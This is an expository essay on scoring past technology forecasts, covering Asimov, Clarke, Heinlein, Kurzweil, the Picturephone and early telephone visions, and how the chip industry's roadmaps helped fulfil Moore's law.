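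Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of everything the three had written outside fiction, and searched them for predictions by computer and by hand. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Much of the timing in the data is therefore Arb's estimate. Graders then sorted the predictions into three groups: correct, incorrect, and ambiguous or near miss. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to go on. Arb offered critics five dollars for every cell in the spreadsheet they persuaded it to change.

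Karnofsky left out ambiguous cases and near misses and looked at horizons of 30 years or more. Clarke was right in 129 of 277 predictions (47 per cent), Asimov in 23 of 52 (44 per cent) and Heinlein in 19 of 60 (32 per cent). On difficult predictions, Clarke got 14 of 24, Asimov 10 of 21 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. He wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was bad because many of the correct predictions were obvious, such as the absence of time travel. Heinlein also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have found one.

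Gavin Leech, one of the researchers at Arb, similarly wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022) that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". He also noticed a bias in himself, as he would often smirk at a claim from the period and then realise that it had come true under a different name. A grader could mark such claims wrong by dismissing them too quickly, or mark almost anything right by looking too hard for a modern equivalent.

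The programmer Dan Luu thought Arb graded too generously. Luu graded predictions as written, counted a near miss as a miss and refused to grade a statement that something "may" happen, because nothing could show it to be false. In Luu's view, Arb gave Asimov credit for several statements that were not predictions. One was a set of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and another held that computers "may well" foster human creativity. Luu also rejected forecasts that an existing trend would grow somewhat. If every ambiguous case and near miss in Arb's data counted as a failure, the scores would drop to 40 per cent for Clarke, 35 for Asimov and 28 for Heinlein. Those scores would not look hopeless, but nobody has published a full rescoring that also removes the statements Luu would not count.

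Luu's own subjects did far worse. Patrick Dixon, the author of *Futurewise* (1998), was right 10 per cent of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent, in the half or so of one book that Luu read. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, who wrote best-sellers about social trends, were mostly too vague to score. For contrast, Luu included people who had been right more often, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions he made in 2004, mostly about the following five to ten years. Luu concluded that accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply, while the futurists had only a superficial understanding.

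This is the opposite of what Wise found about expertise, and the evidence for it is weaker. Luu chose the accurate predictors from memory, as Luu admits, so equally knowledgeable people who were wrong were less likely to make the list. Luu gives the example of Microsoft's chief executive Steve Ballmer, who had excellent information about the industry but declared that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. Deep knowledge may well help, but a fair test would need a list of knowledgeable people drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes.

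### Kurzweil at 7 per cent and at 86

The widest gap between scores concerns Kurzweil, whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made detailed predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil reviewed all 147 of his predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, together 86 per cent, and rated 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Luu found 4 of 59 predictions correct.

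The two figures describe different sets of predictions. Luu took the list from Wikipedia because an admirer had cited that page in support of the 86 per cent. More than half of its items concern 2019, while Kurzweil's 147 all concern 2009. The list also omits some clear cases on both sides, including his failed forecast that life expectancy would pass a hundred by 2019 and his 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which IBM's Deep Blue fulfilled in 1997.

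Even the number of predictions in the book is uncertain. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil once counted 108 and rated 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total. He later counted 147. In 2013, volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong graded 172 predictions for the same target year. A paragraph can yield one prediction or several, so a scorer who splits the successful paragraphs more finely than the failures will raise the percentage without changing any verdict.

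One of the predictions for 2009 shows how much a score depends on the scorer's reading. In Wikipedia's wording, it is: "People use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books." Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized computer existed, and the word "and" requires all four. A scorer who counts each size separately gets one success in four, or perhaps two, since the smartphones of 2009 were only a little larger than a credit card. A scorer who reads it as a prediction that people would carry computers of many small sizes could call it correct. But it names rings and pins, so "partially correct" seems the fairest grade.

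The other prediction was that in 2009 cables would be disappearing and computer peripherals would communicate wirelessly. Luu marked this wrong too, because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. But the list has a separate entry for 2019, in which cables between computers and peripherals "have almost completely disappeared", so Kurzweil must have meant something weaker for 2009. Wireless mice, headsets and home networks were common and spreading that year, so on this reading the 2009 prediction was roughly right and the 2019 one was wrong. Luu, grading strictly, failed the 2009 prediction, but a lenient grader could easily have passed both.

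The grades from Armstrong's volunteers help to separate the effect of who did the grading from the effect of which predictions were graded. Karnofsky reports that the volunteers rated about as many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. A second group graded the predictions for 2019 in 2020. False ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and 52 per cent of verdicts were "false" rather than "weakly false". For predictions about the same year from the same book, outsiders gave Kurzweil about 50 per cent, while he gave himself 86. His score halved again at the longer horizon, and was less than half of that under Luu's stricter grading.

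Luu distrusts the volunteers' figures, and has some reason to, because raters could skip any prediction they liked. Armstrong graded every prediction for 2009, but eight people supplied only 506 ratings between them, about three per prediction. For 2019, Luu averaged the ratings of each prediction and found only 3 of 105 plainly true and 32 plainly false. Averaging is a fairly harsh test, because a few low ratings can pull a prediction below "true" even if most people rated it true. Even so, the scores for 2019 are low whichever of these methods is used. Luu also notes that the correct predictions on the Wikipedia list tended to be dull, such as continued economic growth, while the daring ones failed.

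Other futurists have graded themselves nearly as generously as Kurzweil did. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines rated 66 per cent of his team's forecasts for 2025 as correct, 22 per cent as essentially correct and 12 per cent as partly or wholly wrong. He compared these figures with Kurzweil's count for the end of 2009. If he graded the forecasts at about that time, 2025 was still some fifteen years away, and "correct" could mean only that events seemed to be heading in the predicted direction.

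Some self-graded forecasts score lower. The annual State of AI Report closes with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following issue. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, its editors counted 33 as hits, 13 as partial and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48 per cent. They wrote the predictions to be falsifiable and committed to checking them, which leaves much less room for lenient grading than judging a paragraph from an old book does.

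### Why the scores cannot be ranked

| Source | Sample | Horizon | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Open; checked by 1976 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Eight judges' average rating | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Short to about 20 years | Event within 30% window | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
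| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents | 10 years or more | Event within 30% window | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military statements | 20–30 years | Working system anywhere; partial credit | 0.76 on average |
| Tetlock and colleagues | 42 nuclear and 40 border questions | 5, 10 and 25 years | Brier score (lower is better) | Nuclear: experts 0.034, others 0.057. Borders: 0.097 and 0.092 |
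| Arb, in Karnofsky | 389 predictions by three writers | 30 years or more | Graders' verdict, unclear cases dropped | 44% |
| Luu on Kurzweil | 59 predictions | Mostly 10 or 20 years | Right exactly as written | 7% |
| Kurzweil on himself | 147 predictions | 10 years | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Hines on his own team | Forecasts for 2025 | Over 25 years | Correct or essentially correct | 88% |
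| State of AI Report on itself | 69 predictions | 1 year | Full hits only | 48% |

The scores in the last column are not directly comparable. Kott and Perconti got three different results from the same 81 statements: an average of 0.76, 81 per cent when they counted every statement that was at least half true, and 89 per cent when they counted those that had pointed research in a promising direction. Their 0.76 also cannot be converted into Mullins's terms, because they did not record the year each system arrived. A system that appeared too early would count as a failure under the 30 per cent rule but as a success under theirs.

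The difficulty of the forecasts varies at least as much as the rules. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of the public bets he has settled. As Luu explains, he mostly waits for a rash claim and then bets against it. His perfect record shows good judgement about which bets to take, but his method would never have produced a forecast of the smartphone. Comparing his score with Asimov's would reward him for avoiding the kind of question Asimov tried to answer. Mullins's random-guess baseline does little to correct for this, because it is 21 per cent for every forecast, easy or hard. Tetlock and colleagues came closer by comparing their forecasters with simple rules, such as always predicting no change. Arb's difficulty ratings are a rougher substitute, since graders assigned them decades later and knew the outcomes.

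Comparisons within one study are much safer than comparisons between studies, because the graders and the scoring rule stay the same. One such comparison in Arb's data bears on Wise's claim about inventions and their effects. The graders separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy and culture. The three writers' figures in Karnofsky's account add up to 110 correct out of 216 predictions about technology alone (51 per cent) and 61 correct out of 173 about its interactions (35 per cent). Each of the three did better on technology alone. Wise had found the same difference among Americans writing before 1940, using different graders and a different rule.

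## Why visions fail: feasibility, timing, cost and use

A success rate for past forecasts doesn't explain why a particular one failed, and each kind of mistake calls for a different precaution. Some predicted technologies can't be built. Others arrive decades late, cost more than buyers will pay, or are reasonably priced but find few buyers. A forecast can also correctly predict a machine but leave out large effects it goes on to have.

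### Impossible, late, too expensive or unwanted

Kahn and Wiener expected people to have some influence over the weather by 2000, and the economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, counts this among their failures. From 1962 to 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury dropped silver iodide into hurricanes, hoping to weaken them by freezing their supercooled water (water that is still liquid below its normal freezing point). The researchers eventually found that hurricanes contain little supercooled water and that the changes they had attributed to seeding also happen in unseeded storms, so more money would not have made the method work.

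Fax was invented long before it was widely used. *When Media Are New* (Carey and Elton, 2010) traces it to the middle of the nineteenth century, when inventors sent images over telegraph lines before anyone had a telephone. Fax found a few uses, such as sending weather maps, but failed several times as a general service. One of these failures was the newspaper by radio that Popular Mechanics described in 1938. Offices adopted fax on a large scale only in the 1980s, so someone who correctly predicted its success in 1938 could still have lost everything they invested in it.

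Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built, worked as its designers intended and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. Only fourteen entered airline service, and the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) notes in *What we got wrong* that the aircraft never made the profit it needed. Moon bases probably failed because of cost too. Project Horizon, a 1959 American plan, aimed to put settlers on the Moon by 1967. EUISS attributes its failure to a lack of knowledge at the time, but the planners concluded that a base was feasible but costly. Astronauts walked on the Moon two years after the target date, so cost seems the better explanation.

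EUISS gives Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small screen and a camera, as an example of a product that worked but flopped. It failed partly because it cost 1,500 dollars in 2013 and partly because many people disliked being near someone who might be filming them.

One way to tell whether a vision failed because of cost is to ask whether it would have succeeded if it had been free. Free tickets would have filled Concorde, but free silver iodide would not have stopped a hurricane, and many people would not have used Google Glass even if it had been free.

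People can come to want products they once rejected, however. Meta has since sold millions of camera glasses that look like ordinary glasses. EUISS also gave groceries as an example of something shoppers insisted on buying in person, when online sales were between 0.3 and 7.5 per cent of the total in EU countries. The pandemic that began soon afterwards roughly doubled the online share of food sales in Britain within a year. A judgement that people don't want something applies to a particular product, price and year, and can become as outdated as a forecast.

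### The machines of 2018

In 1968 the Foreign Policy Association published *Toward the Year 2018*, a book in which experts described the technology of fifty years later. The Harvard historian Jill Lepore reread it for the New Yorker at the end of 2018. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* quotes her conclusions that most of the machines people expected had been invented, and that most of them had had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968".

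In WSHU's interview *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago* (2018), the presenters credited a book of predictions for 2018 with foreseeing pocket computers and face-to-face conversation over long distances, but said it was wrong about a universal language and control of the climate. Lepore said the contributors, all men, had thought the machines would be wonderful. Many had expected them to ease hunger, economic inequality and political division, but she thinks they have made these problems worse. Her view is a historian's judgement, and it would be hard to turn into a count made under a written rule, because nobody can observe a 2018 without computers and compare its politics with ours.

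Two contributors were more cautious than that description suggests. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, expected the transmission of pictures and text to become almost as universal as the telephone, but wrote that he could not guess what this would do to the world. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, expected computers to hold tax returns, school transcripts, hospital records and credit ratings, and exchange them over a network. He foresaw a researcher in 2018 using such records to find what people of low IQ with an unemployed relative bought in shops. "Will he have the legal right?" Pool asked, but declined to answer because he thought the book was the wrong place to discuss it.

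The presenter of the radio interview quoted Pool as writing that people would be able to find out anything about anyone without leaving their desks, but those words come from Lepore's summary of his essay. Pool's own example is less striking but more useful to a planner, because it shows who would search, which records they would combine and what might stop them.

So the book did predict the effect that now worries people most. Lepore complains that its contributors left the hard part for later, and that people built the machines without worrying much because they assumed somebody would have found the answers by 2018. One book of essays can't establish what the builders thought, and plenty of Americans were already worried. In 1966 a committee of the House of Representatives held hearings on a proposed National Data Center to pool federal records, which was never built. Americans had foreseen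 the danger, but the institution they feared at the time was the federal government, so the Privacy Act of 1974 restricted what federal agencies could do with personal files and left most private companies alone.

Forecasters also knew that their social predictions were weaker than their technological ones. *The Futurists*, a 1966 essay in Time, described social and political change as far harder to predict than technology. It also reported Buckminster Fuller's belief that politics would fade away once there was plenty for everyone.

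### Who foresaw the telephone

Pool and his students at MIT later collected forecasts about the telephone made between 1876 and the Second World War, and tried to work out which had been good, who had made them and by what methods.

Some of the best visions came from the small group trying to sell telephones. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors in Britain describing cables under the streets, branch wires to houses, shops and factories, and a central office that would connect any two of them. He expected that lines would later connect the central offices of different cities. At the time, customers mostly rented telephones in pairs, for a private line between two fixed places. Bell's father-in-law, Gardiner Hubbard, insisted on leasing telephones instead of selling them, so that the company would keep control of the network as it grew.

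Hubbard also chose Theodore Vail as the manager. According to History of Computer Communications' *Vail Joins the Bell Telephone Company*, Hubbard had met Vail, the head of the Railway Mail Service, on a tour of the mail system and had shown him the pair of telephones he took everywhere. Vail immediately saw their potential. He already ran a national network that had to reach everybody, which may be why the idea of universal telephone service came easily to him.

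Others close to the invention saw much less in it. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* quotes an 1875 letter in which Elisha Gray, Bell's rival, said the "talking telegraph" was scientifically interesting but had no commercial value at present. When Vail resigned to join Bell's company, a senior Post Office official told him he was throwing away an honourable post for a "damned old Yankee notion".

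According to Pool, the good forecasters succeeded because they understood the technology and also had to find people who would pay for it. An engineer could list many things that a wire might carry, but someone running a business also had to ask which customers would want each one, what they already used and what connecting them would cost. Asking these questions ruled out most of the fantasies and favored the telephone exchange, because a telephone that reaches every shop in town is worth more than one that reaches only the owner's warehouse.

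Business experience alone did not prevent such mistakes. William Orton, the president of Western Union, was among the most successful businessmen in the country when he refused to buy Bell's patents for 100,000 dollars in late 1876. His company had more than seven thousand telegraph offices and carried almost twenty million messages that year. Orton understood his existing customers, and American Heritage writes that he saw the visible world of 1876 "all too clearly". He is said to have called the telephone an electrical toy, but that quotation is no better documented than many others about famous blunders. Western Union corrected the mistake within about a year by entering the telephone business with equipment designed by Gray and Thomas Edison, but withdrew in 1879 after Bell's company sued.

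Commercial instinct also led people into dead ends. Before radio, using the telephone to broadcast seemed natural, and Bell had impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 with a recitation from *Hamlet*. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Budapest that sent subscribers news, stock prices, concerts and lectures. It gained more than six thousand subscribers, so Puskas had judged his customers quite well, but he could not foresee radio. This is a reason for some caution about Pool's conclusion. Bell, Hubbard and Vail seem prescient partly because their company succeeded, and it succeeded partly because they could build what they had forecast.

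Forecasts about the telephone's effects on society were much less successful, and are also harder to grade. John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, argued that the telephone had made the skyscraper possible, because without it a tall office building would need so many lifts for messengers that no room would be left for offices. Others expected the telephone to spread people out into suburbs and the countryside. Pool thought it had probably done both. Carty also hoped that a world telephone system would join all people in one brotherhood, which has not happened. Pool warned that working out what an invention did to society is almost as hard as predicting it. This difficulty may explain part of the gap Wise found between forecasts of inventions and forecasts of their effects, since a scorer can look up when a machine appeared but may never settle what it caused.

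### The Picturephone

AT&T's Picturephone was a well-documented forecasting failure, even though the company knew more about telephones and its customers than Bell had. The idea of a telephone with a picture dates from an 1878 *Punch* cartoon, and Bell Labs had a prototype by the late 1950s. AT&T showed the Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, a three-minute call cost $16 to $27, and few people paid.

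In 1970 AT&T launched an improved Picturephone for offices and homes, beginning in Pittsburgh. It predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. In 1973 AT&T gave up on selling the service nationally. *Picturephones, were they true?* (2003), a reader's summary of a historian's article, gives a total of 453 in 1974, less than half of one per cent of the number forecast for 1975.

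All the usual reasons for failure seem to apply. The system worked, but the picture was black and white, about five inches square, with roughly half the lines of a television image, and the sound and picture drifted out of sync. The video part of a call used about 300 times as much bandwidth as the voice. Each set needed three pairs of wires instead of one, and an amplifier every mile. *The Videotelephone* (Snyman, 2023) gives the price as 160 dollars a month for thirty minutes of calls, well over a thousand dollars in today's money, plus 25 cents for each further minute.

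The small number of sets made matters worse. If n people have a Picturephone, each of them can call n − 1 others, and the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

In a city of half a million people, 33 sets allowed only 528 pairs of subscribers to see each other, and each subscriber could see at most 32 others. The 100,000 subscribers forecast for 1975 would have formed about five billion pairs. The product was worth buying only if many others had already bought it, and the forecast did not account for the early years, when few would have.

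According to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, A. Michael Noll, who worked at Bell Labs and AT&T before becoming a professor, thought the product failed because people didn't need to see whom they were talking to, and that technology and cost had little to do with it. When he asked lecture audiences, some people said they would like to see the other person during a call, but very few wanted to be seen, and some would have paid extra to avoid the picture. Noll wrote that AT&T's early research had pointed to a demand for sending graphics, which fax later met. He also blamed management, arguing that once senior people are committed to a product, market research gets distorted until only the good news remains. He put the company's loss at 500 million dollars.

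Noll was still confident in 1992 that the demand wasn't there. *Prospects for video telephony*, a reply, argued that he had overstated his case because costs and data transmission were improving. It predicted that people at home would use video mainly for routine social calls, a forecast that has proved more accurate than Noll's. Skype offered video over the internet in the 2000s, Apple introduced FaceTime in 2010, and in a survey of March 2020 that Snyman cites, 47.6 per cent of adults used FaceTime. Snyman dates the success of video calling to the pandemic that began that year, which would mean the mass market AT&T expected in the mid-1980s arrived about 35 years late.

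Later history came close to testing video calls at a price of zero. Once video cost nothing extra and phones already had cameras, people used it, so price and the number of other users must have mattered more in 1970 than Noll allowed. He was partly right, because people still make many calls without pictures and tend to use video for meetings and for talking with distant relatives. Deaf people, who have perhaps the strongest reason to want a picture, took to video early, and a videophone designed for them sold very well from 2003.

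### Did the Picturephone fail?

The historian Kenneth Lipartito (2003), in *Picturephone and the information age*, asks what "failure" means in such a case. He describes innovation as "a process of social change", in passages quoted by *Picturephones, were they true?*, and says a company has to win over users gradually and build a standard that later products can rest on. AT&T never recruited the first group of enthusiasts, and Lipartito also points to the price, privacy worries and the political struggle over the company's monopoly. The Picturephone was part of a larger vision of one network carrying voice, data, text, graphics and video. NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure* quotes him as saying that when a bold project like this fails, "others continue along the same road".

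Lipartito's argument is a good corrective to treating a commercial failure as proof that an idea was foolish. Someone scoring the prediction of video calling in 1973 would have recorded that people don't want it, and a planner who relied on that score in 2005 would have missed Skype. But some of his readers take his argument too far. The summary concludes that the Picturephone was the precursor of the internet. The two shared a goal, but the internet grew out of a different way of moving data and didn't build on the Picturephone's amplifiers in Pittsburgh.

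Carey and Elton take Lipartito's critique seriously but still use "success" and "failure" in their ordinary sense, judging a product against its aims at launch. This is the right default for a planner, since an investment has to pay back within some period. At a return of 5 per cent a year, a dollar that arrives fifty years late is worth about nine cents. It makes sense to keep one record of the product and its date, and another of the need it was supposed to meet. Carey and Elton recommend searching old failures for near misses, and a planner would look for these in the second record.

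### Testing the general diagnoses

Joseph Corn, a historian of technology, explained such errors with three general fallacies at the end of *Imagining Tomorrow* (1986), a collection about American visions of the future. People assume that a new device will replace everything that came before it, that the rest of society will stay the same, and that the device will cure social problems. AT&T's picture of millions of video subscribers partly reflects the first fallacy, the office film with no women in it shows the second, and the hopes in *Toward the Year 2018* fairly illustrate the third. But Bell's forecast of 1878 was also a vision of total revolution, and it was correct. Corn's fallacies are useful for describing how bad forecasts tend to look, but they can't by themselves distinguish Bell's forecast from those of the men who sold the Picturephone.

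Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, studied forecasts of growth markets in *Megamistakes* (1989). Carroll (2022), in *Surviving Chapter14*, quotes his example of a firm that expected moving pavements to become a six-billion-dollar-a-year industry in the 1980s. Schnaars thought that forecasters fall in love with the technology and forget to ask what the customer gains for the price. Noll admitted that he had been enchanted by the Picturephone. Wymbs and Schnaars (2004), in *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, drew six lessons from the videophone, including that growth often takes longer and reaches a lower level than expected, and that products that depend on complex systems face more obstacles than those that work alone. The last lesson fits the evidence particularly well, since video calls spread once they were software on devices that people had bought for other reasons.

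A planner who always followed Schnaars would underestimate some technologies. Andrew Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, agrees that most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but notes that people expected too little of mobile phones and computers. Carey and Elton give an example of each error. In 1998 the consensus forecast among Wall Street analysts was 30 million satellite telephone subscribers by 2006, but the actual figure was about half a million. In the 1980s the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told AT&T that the whole market for mobile phones in 2000 would be 900,000 subscribers. The United States alone had more than 100 million that year, and AT&T later spent 16 billion dollars to get back into the business it had left. Elton, writing separately about demand for services on future broadband networks, concluded that nobody could predict with confidence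 whether it would be sufficient.

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the British historian David Edgerton argues that historians write about inventions when they should write about the things people use, many of which are old. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, for example, relied on hundreds of thousands of horses. He also argues that a technology's importance depends on how much better it is than the next best alternative. That comparison would have been useful for the Picturephone in 1970, because the alternative was an ordinary telephone that nearly every customer already had and liked. Western Union's messages had no advantage over the telephone, although the company kept sending telegrams until 2006.

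EUISS gives six reasons for forecasting errors: status quo bias, linear thinking, exclusionary thinking (the belief that a new thing must drive out the old), emotion, missing knowledge, and changes of policy. A forecast that fails because policy changed is hardly an error. For example, technicians prevented computers from crashing on 1 January 2000 by acting on the warning. Missing knowledge is a good explanation for the 1937 claim that the world's oil would last fifteen years, since the forecasters could not count undiscovered fields.

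Knowing about these biases helps less than it seems to, because they lead to opposite errors. EUISS says that futurists overlooked women's entry into paid work out of status quo bias. It then criticises a 1983 article for linear thinking. The article calculated that married women in their prime working years would match married men's participation rate of 97.1 per cent within fifteen years if the recent pace continued, but the rate levelled off at about 60 per cent. Warning forecasters against giving the trend too little or too much weight would not have told them how far the rate would rise. Similarly, Orton showed status quo bias, but more of it would have kept Kahn and Wiener from forecasting personal flying platforms.

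The explanation based on exclusionary thinking has the same weakness. EUISS supports it by claiming that the world has 58 million horses today, nearly four times as many as in 1914. That can't be right, since American farms alone had about twenty million horses in 1910. Horses survived, mostly for recreation, but people who expected engines to replace them in ploughing, haulage and war were largely correct.

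### Why computing was easier to forecast

Albright attributes Kahn and Wiener's success in forecasting computers to trends that were already visible in 1967, and the evidence supports him. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and expected it to rise from about 64 to 65,000 by 1975. He later revised the rate to a doubling every two years.

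Fast and steady growth is also forgiving. Suppose that performance doubles every d years, and a forecaster misjudges by a factor k how much of it some application will need. The date is then wrong by

d × log₂ k

If performance doubles every two years and a forecaster misjudges it by a factor of ten, the predicted date is wrong by about 6.6 years, which would fall within the ten-year allowance Mullins gave to a 33-year forecast. A forecaster of computing could therefore be careless about quantities and still predict dates well. In a technology that improves by 2 per cent a year, performance takes 35 years to double, and the same mistake moves the date by more than a century.

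The trend was much less useful for predicting what form machines would take. Kay credits Kahn and Wiener with foreseeing fast data processing, fax machines and even pocket telephones, but says they missed how small and cheap computers would become, so they pictured terminals connected to a central machine. That is slightly harsh, because their list includes a home computer for running the household. Predictions about what programs would be able to do were even less accurate, such as the 1958 prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

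Other fields also had visible trends, but these misled people. In the 1930s a passenger normally crossed the Atlantic by liner in about five days, and by 1969 a jet took six hours, a twentieth of the time. Another improvement of that size would have cut the crossing to eighteen minutes by 1999. Kay notes that the crossing in 1999 took as long as it had in 1969, though the seats were better. The giant supersonic jets on Kahn and Wiener's list were a reasonable extension of aviation's progress in their lifetimes.

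The difference was the cost of each further step. Near the speed of sound, air resistance rises steeply and an aircraft burns much more fuel per passenger, so each gain in speed cost more, as Concorde's owners discovered. Shrinking transistors made each one cheaper, and the savings paid for the next round of shrinking. Someone studying a trend in 1967 could have asked whether each step was becoming more or less expensive, although the answer would have held only while the same physical conditions applied.

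Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose for decades before the trend broke in the early 2000s. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz, but the chips grew too hot, and in 2004 the company cancelled a 4-gigahertz version. Transistors kept shrinking, so a forecast that computing would keep getting cheaper still came true, but a software firm that had counted on faster single processors had to rewrite its programs for chips with several processors.

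## Visions that influence what gets built

Moore's 1965 extrapolation may have helped produce the trend that later confirmed it, because chip makers knew about the forecast and planned products around it. The same doubt applies to Bell, whose company built the telephone network he had forecast. Such forecasts can be counted as successes because they came true, but the forecasters may not have seen further than anyone else.

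A *performative vision* changes the chance of its own fulfilment by moving money, people or rules. Let P₁ be the probability of the event in a world where the vision circulates, and P₀ its probability in a world that differs only in lacking the vision. The effect of the vision is then

Δ = P₁ − P₀

If Δ is positive, the vision helped to fulfil itself. If it is negative, the vision made its own fulfilment less likely, as a heeded warning does. If it is zero, the vision made no difference, and its accuracy came from foresight or luck. Foresight and influence can also occur together, as when someone correctly sees that an event has a 60 per cent chance and, by publicising it, raises the chance to 80 per cent. Nobody can observe the world both with and without the vision, so historians have to estimate P₀ from indirect evidence.

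### From promise to obligation

Sociologists call the study of this effect the sociology of expectations. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, recommend studying how people use pictures of the future to win resources, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, rather than trying to predict the future. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, likewise treat expectations as something that guides research in the present, whether or not they later prove correct.

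In *Promising technology*, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente (1993) argues that visions influence what gets built when people turn promises into requirements. A firm or a group of scientists first makes a broad promise, usually that a new technology will solve a problem everyone recognises. Other people repeat it in grant proposals and company plans until it becomes a shared expectation that nobody has to defend. Funders and research managers then turn it into an agenda of targets and dates. The promise is now an obligation, because funders judge the promoters against the targets and rival firms fear falling behind if they ignore them. When results disappoint, the promoters usually revise the promise and try again.

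The Expectations Network, which researchers in this field set up in 2002, calls expectations "fundamentally decisive" for the fortunes of technologies. It also accepts that early hype is often far out of proportion to the results, which suggests that "decisive" is too strong. Brown and Michael are more careful, separating representations of the future from their effects and pointing out that many past visions of the future failed. Van Lente's steps explain how a promise gets people to start work, but the device may still not function or customers may not want it.

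Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and politics, use the broader idea of the *sociotechnical imaginary*, which they defined in 2015 as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. An imaginary is about the kind of society that technology should serve, whereas a promise is about a particular technology and has identifiable promoters, who may have to abandon it within a few years. Ministries, laws and national rituals sustain an imaginary, so it can outlast many promises. In an earlier comparison, Jasanoff and Kim found that American officials presented the state as responsible for containing a dangerous nuclear technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development.

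*The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) describes how French scientists came home from a 1954 study tour of the United States convinced by the fast breeder, a reactor that can regenerate its own fuel, and promised almost inexhaustible energy. The promise drew on a wider imaginary, the belief that France would use technology to recover the standing it had lost in the war. France gave up on the breeder promise, but it built dozens of reactors of another type and still gets most of its electricity from them.

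### The chip industry's timetable

Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, argues that physics did not make Moore's Law inevitable and that through the 1980s it worked as a self-reinforcing expectation. Makers of DRAM, the standard memory chip, released a new generation every three years with four times the capacity of the last. A firm might have earned more if the whole industry had slowed down, but each kept to the schedule because it expected its competitors to do the same.

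Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed Moore's law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat other firms. Intel could stay on schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and manufacturing equipment in time. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the technology roadmaps, joint schedules for future generations of chips.

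In *International Technology Roadmaps*, Spencer and Seidel describe how the chip industry drew up its first national roadmap. They worked at SEMATECH, a research consortium funded by American chip makers and the Defense Department. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Irving, Texas, and listed what each generation of chips would need up to 2007. They also divided up the manufacturing cost, allowing 35 per cent for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns. A company that made lithography machines could find its own target in the document, so van Lente's conversion of a promise into a requirement happened almost literally. The participants also concluded that the industry's research spending was unbalanced, and in 1993 SEMATECH's board ordered new work on chip design, testing and packaging, which is good evidence that the roadmap affected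 spending.

Almost 300 people met in 1994 to revise the roadmap. Many experts doubted that Moore's pace could last another fifteen years, but the participants could not agree on how much progress would slow, so they kept Moore's pace. They listed a date for each generation of chips, identified by the size of its smallest feature in nanometres (nm). The first date was 1995, for the 350 nm generation. Firms then reached the next three generations ahead of schedule, by a growing margin.

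| Feature size | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Introduced | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 | −1 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 | −2 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 | −3 |

All three would count as successes under Mullins's 30 per cent rule, because the horizons of four, seven and ten years allow errors of 1.2, 2.1 and 3 years. A scorer using that rule would judge the roadmap accurate and miss that firms were racing to beat it.

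The race had large economic effects. Flamm estimates that each new generation cut the cost of a component to about 0.35 of its previous level. If n years pass between generations, the annual fall in cost is

1 − 0.35^(1/n)

This comes to about 30 per cent a year with three years between generations and 41 per cent with two.

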